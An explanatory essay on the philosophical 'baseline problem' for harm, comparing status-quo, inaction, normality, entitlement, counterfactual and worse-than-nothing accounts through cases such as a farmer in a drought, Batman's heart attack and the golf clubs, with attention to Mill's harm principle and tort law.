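# Baselines for harm: what a person must be worse off than

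## Why harm needs a comparison

In ethics and in law, to harm someone is usually to make that person worse off. "Worse off" is a comparative expression, like "taller", so a claim of harm is incomplete until we specify what the person is worse off than. Philosophers call this point of comparison a baseline. It might be the person's condition before the act, how things would have gone without the act, or what somebody owed the person. In simple cases, these baselines give the same answer. When they disagree, the same act can count as a harm on one baseline and a benefit on another.

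As Immerman explains in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, a comparative account of harm counts an action or event as harming a person if it leaves that person worse off than in a contrast case, called the baseline. The account compares two conditions of the same person, not two people, and the same act can affect different people differently. For example, a politician who makes a devastating point in a debate helps one candidate and harms the other.

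### Well-being, events and overall harm

Well-being means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers dispute what it consists in (pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods such as health and friendship), but Petersen's *Harm and Criminalization* (2020) separates that dispute from the question of the baseline. Someone who thinks harm consists in lost autonomy or a damaged character, rather than lost well-being, still has to say what the loss is measured against.

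People can be harmed by actions and also by events that nobody causes, such as Immerman's example of a falling tree branch that injures a shoulder. This matters to the choice of baseline, because some comparisons make sense only for agents. We can compare what a careless driver did with what the driver ought to have done, but we can't do the same for a branch, because it has no duties. Immerman treats this as a limitation of the fulfilled-duties baseline, but not a serious one, since ethics is mostly about actions.

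Overall harm is harm on balance, counting both the good and bad effects of an act on a person. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, gives the case of a parent who uses moderate force to hold a struggling child still for a vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect but probably not overall. In a similar case from Immerman, a bystander pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car and the pedestrian skins a knee. Most writers on baselines are concerned with overall harm, though not all of them consider it the basic notion. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, suspects that the everyday word refers to the particular injury, such as the skinned knee. Some disputes over whether an act "really" harmed someone come from confusing a particular injury with overall harm.

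Some philosophers deny that harm is comparative at all. If they were right, the baseline problem would disappear. Seana Shiffrin, whose account Rabenberg examines, holds that a harm is a condition severely at odds with a person's will. A broader version says that to suffer harm is to be in a bad state, below some threshold of acceptability. Rabenberg replies with cases in which being harmed and being badly off do not coincide. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is not badly off, nor is a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence, yet Rabenberg thinks both have suffered harm (Shiffrin disagrees about the billionaire). A magician who replaces a person's torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts to raise has caused a state that is bad in itself, but has harmed nobody.

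The verdict in the magician's case depends on the alternative having been no arm. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, makes a similar point from the meaning of the word "harm", which, unlike mere badness, implies a change that something brought about. Blindness is bad for a person whatever its history, but calling it a harm draws attention to that history. These arguments seem strong enough to justify keeping a comparison in an account of harm, although they leave open which comparison to use. The most popular choice is still the counterfactual comparison with what would have happened otherwise. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper in which Adam Wingårdh criticises such accounts but calls them dominant.

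### A farmer in a drought

Suppose a farmer takes water from a stream, a landowner upstream can release more into it, and more water is always better for the farmer. Last month the farmer received 10 units. Now there is a drought, and the stream alone would provide 6. The owner usually releases 2 more in droughts, which would give the farmer 8, and has signed a contract to release 3, which would give the farmer 9. This time the owner releases 1, so the farmer gets 7. The other four amounts represent the main candidates for the baseline, and whether the owner has harmed the farmer depends on which one we use.

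| Baseline | Comparison situation | Water in that situation | The farmer, with 7, is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The existing state of affairs, here last month's supply | 10 | 3 worse off |
| Inaction | How things would have gone had the owner done nothing | 6 | 1 better off |
| Normality | The usual or expected course of events in a drought | 8 | 1 worse off |
| Entitlement | How the farmer would have fared had the owner released what the contract required | 9 | 2 worse off |
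| Counterfactual | How the farmer would have fared had this release not occurred | Depends on what the owner would have done instead | Not yet settled |

The last row is blank because the story doesn't say what the owner would have done otherwise. If the owner was choosing between releasing 1 unit and none, the farmer would otherwise have had 6, and the counterfactual baseline matches the inaction baseline. The figure is 8 if the owner would otherwise have followed habit, and 9 if the owner's lawyer would have insisted on the contract. "Had the owner not done this" and "had the owner done nothing" describe the same situation only if the owner would otherwise have done nothing.

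The status quo row uses the situation at a single time, last month. People also use "status quo" to mean a course of events already under way and left undisturbed, and in a drought that course leads to less than 10.

Every baseline with a number would show a loss if the owner had dammed the stream and left the farmer 2 units, and a gain if the owner had released 5, for a total of 11. The baselines give different results only between 6 and 10, and the farmer's 7 falls in that range. Petersen suggests that this pattern may explain why philosophers have written so little about baselines, since the most obvious harms count as harms on almost any of them.

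Units of water only stand in for well-being. If the crop dies below 8 units, dropping from 8 to 7 is far worse for the farmer than dropping from 10 to 9. Northcott makes the general point in reply to Matthew Hanser, who objected that comparative accounts look only at the size of a drop, even though a drop of a given size seems to matter more if it pushes someone below an important threshold. Northcott replies that the problem is the measure. Money, for instance, is a poor measure of well-being, and a better one would show a larger loss for the person who started with little. So measuring a harm requires both a baseline to measure from and an account of well-being to determine the size of the loss.

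Northcott also writes the missing comparison into the definition of harm. Let *c* be the actual event and *e* its result, and let *c\** be a contrasting event and *e\** the result it would have had. A person suffers harm just in case

1. *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**, and
2. *e* leaves the person worse off than *e\** would have.

For the farmer, *c* is the release of 1 unit and *e* is a supply of 7. The farmer is harmed if *c\** is a release of 2, since *e\** is then 8, but not if *c\** is no release, since *e\** is then 6. Northcott accepts both results. On his view, "the owner harmed the farmer" is short for a longer claim that includes the contrast. Once the speaker has fixed the contrast, the longer claim is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened.

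The philosopher Thomas Søbirk Petersen asks the farmer's question in the title of a paper, "Being Worse Off: But in Comparison with What?" Aarhus University's *Guestspeaker* notice lists a talk with the same title and a subtitle that uses the name "the baseline problem" for the question. In a later chapter, Petersen sorts the answers into temporal baselines (the person's earlier condition), "baselines from mankind" (a condition normal for human beings) and counterfactual ones. He considers the counterfactual kind the best of the three but finds that it also has problematic implications. He names only a handful of earlier writers on the question, including Joel Feinberg, Joseph Raz and Alastair Norcross.

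### What people use the concept for

People attach different consequences to the word "harm", so listing the comparisons is not enough. It would be enough if the only issue were how to describe the farmer's month.

One of them is a limit on liberty. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows a society to exercise power over its members against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Suppose the state wants to order the owner to open the gates further. A believer in the principle who measures harm from inaction has to say that the release harmed nobody, so the principle rules the order out. If harm is measured from 8, 9 or 10, there is a harm to prevent, and the principle does not rule the order out. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, warns that the principle will not protect liberty sufficiently if any negative effect on a person may count as harm. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in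 *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, ask for a workable line between harms and negative effects that are not harms, such as mere offence. They add that even a harm supplies only a reason for coercion, which other reasons may outweigh. A higher baseline still gives the state more such reasons.

Before a court can order the owner to compensate the farmer, it has to decide whether the owner harmed the farmer and how large the loss is. The table gives possible losses of 1, 2 or 3 units, or none. Eggleston says a definite answer to the question of harm is critical for some purposes, including tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

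We also distinguish a strict duty not to harm from a weaker duty to help. The encyclopedia entry *Killing and letting die* (2001) reports the common-sense view that we may not kill people but have a much more limited duty to aid them. Immerman gives the example of an uncle or aunt who ignores a niece at the beach while she drowns. That is extremely bad, but drowning her would be worse. Some philosophers reject this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if allowing harm is as bad as doing it, there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

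The distinction between harming and failing to benefit depends on a baseline, and it is not quite the same as the distinction between doing and allowing. If the baseline is inaction, the owner gave the farmer 1 unit, and any complaint is about stinginess. If the baseline is the contract, the owner inflicted a loss of 2, and the strict duty applies. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes Raz endorsing the second way of talking: "One can harm another by denying him what is due to him." It is disputed whether any difference between harming and failing to benefit remains under such a baseline.

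### Tests for a baseline

A baseline should give plausible results. Ben Bradley calls this requirement extensional adequacy: a theory must imply that there is harm where there evidently is some and not where there evidently is none. Rabenberg adopts Bradley's list of requirements for a theory of harm with some reservations. The before-and-after comparison has trouble meeting this requirement. Immerman describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline without stopping it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, yet the doctor has helped. Northcott cites the reverse case, in which someone stops a surgeon from curing a blind person. The patient is no worse off than before but has been harmed.

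Some philosophers still defend the status quo as the baseline. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that the counterexamples thought to be fatal to the temporal comparison are not. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, requires that the event *cause* the person to be worse off than before, and Immerman grants that this kind of requirement handles the case of the sick patient, since the treatment does not cause the decline. Rival accounts also have problems. Counterfactual comparisons struggle with preemption, where an act causes a bad result that something else would have caused or exceeded anyway, and with the case of the friend who keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them away.

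The choice of baseline should be principled as well as give plausible verdicts, because anyone allowed to switch baselines from case to case can get whatever verdict seems right. Immerman has a principled reason for rejecting the simple before-and-after comparison, which is that a good baseline holds external factors constant, so that the doctor is not blamed for the disease. The same reasoning counts against holding the owner responsible for all 3 units of the farmer's drop from last month, since the drought alone lowered the stream to 6.

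Norcross doubts that a single principled choice exists. In a case that Eggleston discusses, Norcross's father writes a will that leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, and as an undutiful son he deserves none. It may be true to say that the will harmed him in a conversation about his plans for the whole estate, and that it benefited him in a conversation about his conduct as a son. Norcross thinks the context of the conversation determines the comparison, and that there is no further fact about whether the will harmed him. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truthfully say, "Yesterday I called this act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." A contextualist can reply that the speaker has only failed to mention that the comparison changed. This reply explains well enough why the statement sounds odd, but it doesn't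 much help the farmer and the owner, because each will already have chosen a comparison before they get to court.

Finally, a baseline should suit its purpose. According to Bradley's list, harm should be worth caring about when people deliberate about their own good and be the sort of thing moral restrictions could sensibly concern, and an account of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. Rabenberg treats all of these as guidelines rather than constraints, which seems wise, since their importance depends on who is using the account. Immerman notes that defining harm in moral terms is circular for anyone who wants to explain moral duties by appeal to harm, but adds that not everyone wants to do that. Using the contract's 9 units as the baseline would be circular for a philosopher who hopes to derive the duty to keep contracts from a duty not to harm, but not for a judge applying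 the contract.

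## What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual baseline makes no mention of duties, so it avoids the circularity of using the contract's 9 units as the baseline. It also requires no information about custom or the person's earlier condition. On the resulting view, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person overall if and only if things would have gone better for that person without it, and benefits the person if and only if things would have gone worse without it.

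Its defenders usually explain "would have been" with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. We look for the world most similar to the actual one in which the event does not happen, and see how the person fares there. Let *w*(actual) be the person's lifetime well-being as things went, and *w*(without *e*) their lifetime well-being in the nearest world without event *e*. Then *e* harms the person when

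*w*(without *e*) > *w*(actual),

and the size of the harm is the difference.

Because the formula measures what the event changed, it can explain how a loss can be a harm even if nothing unpleasant follows. Suppose someone dies in an accident with a lifetime total of 50 and would otherwise have reached 90. The accident did 40 units of harm, although a dead person feels no pain. Some accounts instead define harming as causing an intrinsically bad state. As Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, being dead is not usually thought to be such a state, so painless killing would be harmless on these accounts. The formula also covers people who block a benefit. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, gives the example of a thief who steals medicine on its way to a patient, who then dies without it.

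### Preemption

Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack, and with the rest of the story unchanged, the cannonball would have killed Batman a moment later, and his lifetime total would have been almost the same. By the formula, then, the heart attack did him no overall harm, and it did him some good if the cannonball would have hurt more. Bradley finds this wrong, because the heart attack killed Batman and it seems irrelevant that something else was about to kill him.

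One reply is to accept the verdict and say that the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect but not overall. Hanna defends this reply and notes that Bradley concedes part of it, namely that Batman probably wouldn't care which of the two killed him, and shouldn't. But it is hard to explain how the heart attack harmed him even in one respect. A painless killing normally harms someone in a respect because it prevents later good things, and the heart attack prevented hardly any, since Batman had only a moment left. Hanna therefore adds that an event can be harmful in a respect because it belongs to a group of events that together do harm.

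Neil Feit, who developed a suggestion of Derek Parfit's, has the best-known theory of such groups. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Take away one shot and the victim still dies, so by the formula neither shot harms the victim. Take away both and the victim lives. Feit keeps the formula for single events and adds that the two shots harm the victim together, much as pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state a simple version of the idea. A group of events harms a person if and only if

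1. the person would have been better off had none of the events in the group occurred, and
2. no smaller group within it meets condition 1.

Condition 2 is meant to exclude irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby, but it excludes too much. Suppose two people each inject a harmless substance into a victim, and the mixture is deadly. The victim would have lived if either injection had been missing, so each injection meets condition 1 on its own and the pair fails condition 2. The conditions therefore imply that each injection harms the victim but the two together do not.

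Feit's own version also counts any collection of harmful groups as harmful. That solves the injections case but creates a problem in another. Someone takes two pills, either of which would have cured their headache alone, and the two together cause heartburn. The person would have taken each pill even without the other. Each pill therefore left them worse off than they would have been without it, so each pill is a harm, and so is the pair. But without the pair the headache would have continued, so by the parallel rule for benefits the pair is also a benefit. As Carlson and colleagues say, nothing can both harm and benefit the same person overall. They also doubt that membership in a harmful group captures what we wanted to say about each shooter, because someone who fires into the victim's dead body can also belong to such a group.

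Plural harm is even less help with a case from Norcross (2005), in *Harming In Context*. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach famous for his temper, chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has learned anger-management techniques, and had he not applied them he would have dismembered Phil. In the nearest world where Knight doesn't choke Phil, he dismembers him, so the formula implies that Knight benefited Phil by choking him. We can't group the dismemberment with the choking, as we grouped the two shots, because the dismemberment never happened. Jedenheim Edling revised plural harm to deal with Norcross's cases, but Carlson and colleagues show that the revision still implies that the two pills are both a harm and a benefit.

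Eggleston points out that the more malevolent people are, the more of their cruelties count as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse. Likewise, more of people's good deeds count as harms the more benevolent they are, because they would otherwise have done something even better. This seems a worse problem than the cannonball, because it's reasonable to hold an external threat fixed when we ask what a heart attack changed, but much less reasonable to let attackers' own bad character lower the baseline.

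Hanna agrees that the formula needs a change here, at least if Knight was in control of himself. If choking Phil was the only way Knight could stop himself from doing worse, Hanna thinks Knight did benefit Phil. For free acts, Hanna compares what happened with the nearest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type, where the type depends on the agent's fundamental intention. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil, and his restraint only affected how he did it. So Hanna compares the choking with a world in which Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all, and it counts as a harm.

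This gives the right result for Knight, but it depends on the controversial assumption that people who act freely could have done otherwise, and on being able to tell which intentions are fundamental. Suppose Knight kicks Phil because he is willing to give up stealing Phil's savings only if he can kick him. To count the kick as a harm, Hanna has to say that Knight's fundamental intention was "to either steal from Phil or kick Phil", which looks like an intention invented for the theory. The change also applies only where the same agent would have done the worse thing. If Knight's choking Phil had stopped somebody else from dismembering him, the choking would again count as a benefit, and Hanna accepts that result. Immerman's worse-than-nothing account makes the simpler change of comparing what Knight did with his doing nothing.

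### The golf clubs

In Bradley's other case, Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Batman hadn't changed his mind, he would have given Robin the clubs and Robin would have been happier, so the formula implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley objects that Batman merely failed to benefit him. The formula can't distinguish harming from failing to benefit, because it depends only on whether Robin would have been better off, not on whether he lost something or never received it.

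The problem is narrower than it seems. Hanna points out that the account is about events, and not giving someone a present isn't obviously an event. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile but decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. So on this account, Batman does not harm Robin every time he fails to give him a gift.

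Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, also relies on which world is nearest. In one example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead but then decides to keep it. If the change of mind shows that Archie was never likely to part with the hat, then Jughead also lacks the hat in the nearest world where Archie doesn't change his mind, and Archie has merely failed to benefit him. For Klocksiem, the difference between harming and failing to benefit depends largely on how near the better world was. But Hanna adds a fashion critic who mocks the hat and makes Archie worry that Jughead won't like it. Archie might well have handed over the hat if the critic hadn't swayed him, so keeping it counts as a harm.

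Hanna accepts the verdict in cases like this, arguing that the Joker harmed Robin by stopping the gift. The Joker affected Robin only through Batman's change of mind, so if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too. This argument depends on the claim that the Joker harmed Robin. The stolen medicine case makes that claim more plausible, but the patient needed the medicine to live, and Robin can do without golf clubs. Someone who thinks losing the clubs is too trivial to count as harm can keep the account and add a minimum size for harms. Hanna admits that the loss of a large enough gift would still exceed any sensible minimum.

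If Batman was about to give Robin a fortune, he did Robin a very large harm by changing his mind. Hanna replies that a large harm need not be a morally weighty one, and that Batman may have good enough reasons to keep his money. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the idea that we always have especially strong reasons not to harm, which is a large part of why people want to distinguish harming from failing to benefit. It also weakens Mill's harm principle as a protection for liberty, since the principle would no longer rule out interference when the landowner upstream merely changes their mind about a favour.

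Klocksiem has since proposed another reply, which separates whether there is a harm from who is responsible for it. Robin could then suffer a harm that we should not attribute to Batman. *Doing Harm*, a response to Klocksiem, raises three sets of problems for the proposal.

### Are two levels of well-being enough?

In a mirror image of Knight's case, Johansson and Risberg imagine that Batman owns two sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one, which is still very good. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the better set. Robin is therefore worse off than he would have been, so the formula implies that Batman harmed him by giving him a generous present.

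Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2021), in *Well-Being Counterfactualist Accounts of Harm and Benefit*, argue that no adjustment to the formula will fit all these cases if it uses only how well off the person would be if an event occurred and how well off they would be if it did not. Some invented figures make this plausible. Suppose Phil's well-being is 40 after Knight chokes him and would otherwise have been 5. A passer-by who shoves Phil out of the path of a truck, and bruises his neck, could also leave him at 40 instead of 5. Knight harmed Phil and the passer-by saved him, but a rule that uses only the two numbers has to treat both acts alike.

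Their own argument is that an act that would harm someone cannot leave that person much better off than an alternative that would benefit them. A game of darts in Carlson's *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (2018) shows how the formula breaks this rule. Board 1 pays $1,000 and has a thin ring around it that pays $1,200, though the player isn't good enough to hit the ring on purpose. Board 2 pays $100 and has no ring. If the player hits board 1, they would have hit the ring had they missed, so by the formula hitting board 1 would harm them. If the player hits board 2, they would have won nothing had they missed, so hitting board 2 would benefit them. Yet hitting board 1 leaves the player $900 better off than hitting board 2, so they have no reason to aim for board 2.

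A defender may answer that a player who missed board 1 might have hit the ring or might have won nothing. Then hitting board 1 is neither a harm nor a benefit. But hitting the $100 board is still a benefit, and as Carlson says, the recommendation is still absurd. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a larger worry about such answers in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*. They argue that if physical processes are chancy, as our best physics suggests, there is hardly ever a definite fact about what would have happened, and so hardly ever a definite fact about harm.

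Feit responds to the argument about options by saying that an act the formula counts as harmful may still belong to a group of events that benefits the person. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reply that there isn't always such a group, and that where there is one, it may be irrelevant to the comparison between the options. Learning that a bad option also belongs to a harmful group does not make it easier to believe that the option is a benefit.

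Another possible solution is to say that an act harms someone whenever the agent could have done something better for that person. This gives sensible results for the two dartboards, but it also means that giving someone any present short of the best possible one harms them. Carlson adds that it doesn't help with events that aren't acts. Suppose a machine tosses one of two coins. The first pays $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails, and the second costs $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. If either coin hadn't landed tails, it would have landed heads. So tails on the first coin, which wins $1,000, counts as a harm, and tails on the second, which loses $1,000, counts as a benefit.

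A more popular repair adds causation. In what Johansson and Risberg consider perhaps its most promising form, an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be in a state they would have been better off not being in. The comparison is now with the absence of the resulting state, rather than the absence of the event. Batman's heart attack caused him to be dead, and he would have been better off not being dead, so it harmed him. The causal condition also deals with the case of an all-knowing being who believes that Robin is in pain. Had the being not believed this, Robin would not have been in pain, so the original formula counts the belief as a harm. The causal version does not, because the belief does not cause the pain.

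Johansson and Risberg find other counterexamples to the causal view. In one, a hundred fans queue up to cure a sick Batman, who will take only one pill. Any of the first ninety-nine pills would bring him to the same moderately high level of well-being, and the last, which tastes of strawberries, would bring him to a slightly higher one. The first fan cures him. If he had not been at the moderately high level, he would have taken the strawberry pill and been better off, so the first fan's cure counts as a harm on the causal view.

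They conclude that to harm people is simply to affect their well-being adversely, and don't try to define "adversely affect" in terms of causes or counterfactuals. This fits our judgments about the cases, but largely because "adversely affect" means almost the same as "harm", the notion we wanted explained. A court could not use this definition to decide which quantity of water to subtract from the farmer's 7.

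### Letting the conversation choose

Norcross, who devised the Knight case, gives it the same contextualist treatment as his father's will. An act harms a person when it leaves them worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation. People discussing the attack on Phil will normally compare it with leaving him alone, so their claim that Knight harmed him is true. In a discussion of whether anger-management classes work, the relevant comparison might instead be with the dismemberment.

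In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong finds it hard to specify the appropriate alternative. Reasonable people could disagree about it, and Norcross has no general rule to settle it. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* starts instead from the situation, which raises a question about what would be good for the person. Only some of the available acts are directly relevant to that question.

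Eggleston, who defends what he calls the standard account against Norcross, agrees that the Knight case defeats the nearest-world reading. But "had the act not been performed" could also mean that the agent was inactive, or was absent from the scene. Norcross argues against these readings too, with a case in which an agent sits in front of a hundred buttons. If she presses none, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the suffering slightly, button 98 slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. She presses 99. The victim would have suffered more had she been inactive or absent, so on both readings she benefited him, but Norcross thinks she obviously harmed him.

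Eggleston accepts that she benefited the victim, and says that only a monster would choose 99. He then adds buttons 100 to 110, where 100 has the same result as pressing nothing and the others are worse. Pressing 99 now looks more like a benefit, and it would be strange if adding buttons that nobody presses could change whether it is one. Norcross (2025) replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that the verdict doesn't change, because in almost any conversation people would still compare 99 with 0, which is just as easy to press. He also says that if pressing 99 really is a benefit, that fact is useless to anyone who has to choose a button or judge the choice.

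This last point is strong, but it comes with a drawback, since Norcross also thinks that harm plays no fundamental role in morality. Eggleston's other objection is that contextualism makes ordinary speakers wrong about what "harm" means, because they don't think its meaning shifts with the conversation. Norcross replies by comparing "harm" to "polite". Many people once thought the standards of politeness were universal, but it is now widely accepted that they vary with the setting. He also uses a comparison to answer Eggleston's odd sentence about yesterday's harming. Someone who has travelled overnight can truthfully report that they said "it happened here" yesterday, and then deny that it happened here.

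Norcross also points out that at most one of Eggleston's two readings can be correct. Suppose someone else would have taken over the controls if the agent had not been there, and would have pressed 0. When she presses 99, the victim suffers slightly less pain than if she had sat still, but he would have suffered none if she had been absent.

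## Doing nothing as the comparison

Eggleston suggested that "had the act not been performed" might mean that the agent was inactive. Immerman builds a whole account of harm on a comparison close to this one. On his worse-than-nothing account, an act harms someone just in case it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. In the notation of the counterfactual formula, A's act harms B overall when

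*w*(A does nothing to B) > *w*(actual).

We imagine the person doing nothing only for the time that the act took. To decide whether a boy harmed his sister by knocking over her Lego tower, we imagine him leaving her alone for those few seconds, not for the whole afternoon. "Doing" also includes what things that aren't agents do, so we can ask how someone would have fared if a falling branch had done nothing to them.

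Doing nothing to B differs both from being idle and from what A would have done instead. In Immerman's example, A bops B on the shoulder, but would otherwise have pulled B's hair. If A had done nothing to B, A would have pestered the person in the next seat. Suppose B's well-being is 8 after the bop, and would have been 5 after the hair-pulling and 10 if A had pestered the other person. The counterfactual account compares 8 with 5 and counts the bop as a benefit. The worse-than-nothing account compares 8 with 10 and counts it as a harm.

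The same change makes Knight's choking of Phil a harm, and it also stops some kind acts from counting as harms. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with a few kind words, when he would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that pleased her even more. The counterfactual formula counts the kind words as a harm, but they left her better off than if he had done nothing. In the golf clubs case, Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him, so Batman merely failed to benefit him. This is still true if the Joker persuades Batman to hand over the clubs, which is plainly an action rather than an omission.

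### Three requirements

Immerman argues for the account from three requirements on a good baseline. The first is that it hold external factors constant. For his patient with the worsening disease, a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the treatment with those of the disease. Medical researchers avoid this by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The disease is external because the treatment didn't cause it and it would have continued without it. If the treatment caused a second illness, that illness would not be external, and the baseline should leave it out along with the treatment.

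Asking only whether the act *caused* the person to be worse off than before would also leave out the disease. But pushing a pedestrian out of the way of a car causes the skinned knee, and Immerman still counts the push as a benefit overall. He concludes that the baseline must be counterfactual.

He also requires the baseline to replace the act with something neutral. Otherwise a vicious act can look good compared with a worse attack, and a kind act can look bad compared with a generous present. "Neutral" could be meant morally, so that the agent meets every obligation but goes no further, as Knight would have done by nodding calmly at Phil or wishing him a pleasant day. Or it could be meant descriptively, so that the agent just leaves the other person alone.

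Immerman chooses between these baselines using his remaining requirement, that harm and obligation be independent. People sometimes have an obligation to harm, as when a parent can protect a child from an attacking dog only by injuring the dog. They can also break an obligation while helping someone. Immerman imagines promising his spouse to do something nice for his in-laws and then falling a little short. His in-laws are better off than if he had done nothing, but worse off than if he had done the moral minimum, which included keeping the promise. He also finds support in ordinary speech. A police officer who answers a complaint with "I didn't do anything to him" is denying the harm, while one who answers "I was just doing what I was supposed to" seems to be excusing it.

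### Do the requirements lead to this account?

Immerman holds that only an account of this sort can meet all three requirements. These requirements exclude several rivals, but they don't single out doing nothing, because the agent's absence and the agent's usual behaviour are also descriptive comparisons.

In the drought, for example, the owner usually releases 2 units, which would leave the farmer with 8. This release isn't neutral if we measure from the 6 units the stream would supply alone, because it benefits the farmer, but measuring from 6 means we have already chosen the baseline. Immerman's minimal definition of neutral behaviour is behaviour that neither helps nor harms, and he sees that this makes the requirement circular. He replies that a condition on a theory may mention the thing the theory is about. For instance, we can require a theory of knowledge to imply that people know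 whatever follows from what they know, and reject theories that don't. That seems right, and the requirement excludes dismemberment as a baseline, because everyone agrees that dismemberment is a harm. But it can't settle a dispute about whether the proposed baseline is itself harmless.

The account also has trouble with the requirement to hold external factors constant. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, imagine that Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing to Brian, there would have been neither kick nor song, and Brian would have been better off, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. In a companion case, where the kick is softer and the song much nicer, it implies that the kick did no harm. The counterfactual account gets both cases right, because Alexander would still have kicked Brian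 without singing to him, and would still have sung without kicking him.

The trouble arises because "doing nothing to Brian" removes everything Alexander was doing to him, not just the act we are asking about. The kick is external to the song by Immerman's own test, since the song didn't cause the kick, which would have happened anyway. So the account fails the requirement he began with.

One repair compares Alexander *only* singing with his doing nothing to Brian. Johansson and Risberg respond with an example of two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. Injecting both causes the recipient only pleasure, yet the repaired account counts each injection as a harm. Another repair removes the singing without replacing it. But if Alexander only wanted to show that he could do two things at once, he wouldn't have kicked without singing.

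A safer approach is to assess everything an agent does to a person together. Johansson and Risberg allow that this may give plausible verdicts about the agent's total effect on that person, but they find it disappointing as a theory of harm because it doesn't tell us which acts are harmful. It would also be a poor rule for a court, since someone could escape liability for kicking a person by also giving them a large enough benefit.

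### Doing nothing to someone

Even when an agent does only one thing, it can be hard to say what doing nothing would have been. If the owner's gates stay shut until someone opens them, doing nothing leaves the farmer with 6 units. If they open automatically in a drought and release 2, doing nothing leaves the farmer with 8, and an owner who reduces the release to 1 harms the farmer. This difference is reasonable enough, but it means that whether the owner does harm depends on how the gates work.

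Immerman himself raises a more general difficulty, which is that, strictly speaking, we hardly ever do nothing to the people around us. Two people in a room affect each other merely by breathing, because each leaves slightly less oxygen for the other. He suggests that "doing nothing" could mean doing *virtually* nothing, or neither harming nor benefiting, but he doesn't choose between them. If it means neither harming nor benefiting, the account defines harm in terms of harm. The comparison with theories of knowledge doesn't help here, because it was used to defend circularity in a condition on a theory, not in the theory itself.

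That leaves "virtually nothing", which could mean hardly moving or having hardly any effect. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, describes a case where the difference matters. Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he keeps perfectly still for two minutes, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, but any movement will prevent this. Suppose that the circuit gives a painful shock to someone next door. Henry does virtually nothing to his neighbour in the first sense if he sits still, but in the second sense only if he moves. However, an effect on someone's well-being is a difference from how they would otherwise have fared, so using the second sense to define the baseline requires another baseline.

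The account also depends heavily on the word "to". Immerman describes a park ranger who moves a dead tree off a path, and a boulder later rolls down the path into someone. He says that the ranger enabled the harm but didn't do it. Yet the victim would have been better off if the ranger had left the tree alone, so Immerman's verdict requires that moving the tree was not doing anything *to* the victim. It is then unclear why a thief who intercepts a patient's medicine does anything to the patient, and the theft looks like an obvious harm. In a similar case from Bennett, someone kicks away a rock that would have stopped a rolling vehicle. We can properly say that the kick "allowed" the vehicle to roll on, but Bennett thinks the person who kicked the rock plainly made the crash happen. Without a theory of when we do something *to* a person, we can't use the account to decide whether the ranger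 and the thief are alike.

### Neglect and other disastrous inaction

An owner who adopts a dog and then ignores it seems to leave the dog no worse off than doing nothing would, because neglect is a way of doing nothing. The account therefore implies that the owner doesn't harm the dog, and that parents who fail to feed a child don't harm the child. Immerman accepts this but argues that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. He holds only that harming is worse than failing to benefit *other things being equal*. Walking past a drowning child is a failure to benefit, but it is far worse than treading on a stranger's foot, which is a harm. He suggests that neglect is especially bad because it usually causes a lot of suffering and because the person has taken on an obligation to help. He could add that the counterfactual account does worse here, since it implies that neglect benefits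 the dog whenever a cruel owner would otherwise have abused it.

This reply lets us keep the judgment that neglect is wrong, but it's less helpful for the other purposes for which we use the concept of harm. If starving a child isn't a harm, Mill's harm principle doesn't permit laws that force parents to feed their children. Someone who accepts both the principle and Immerman's account has to reject these laws or add another ground for coercion.

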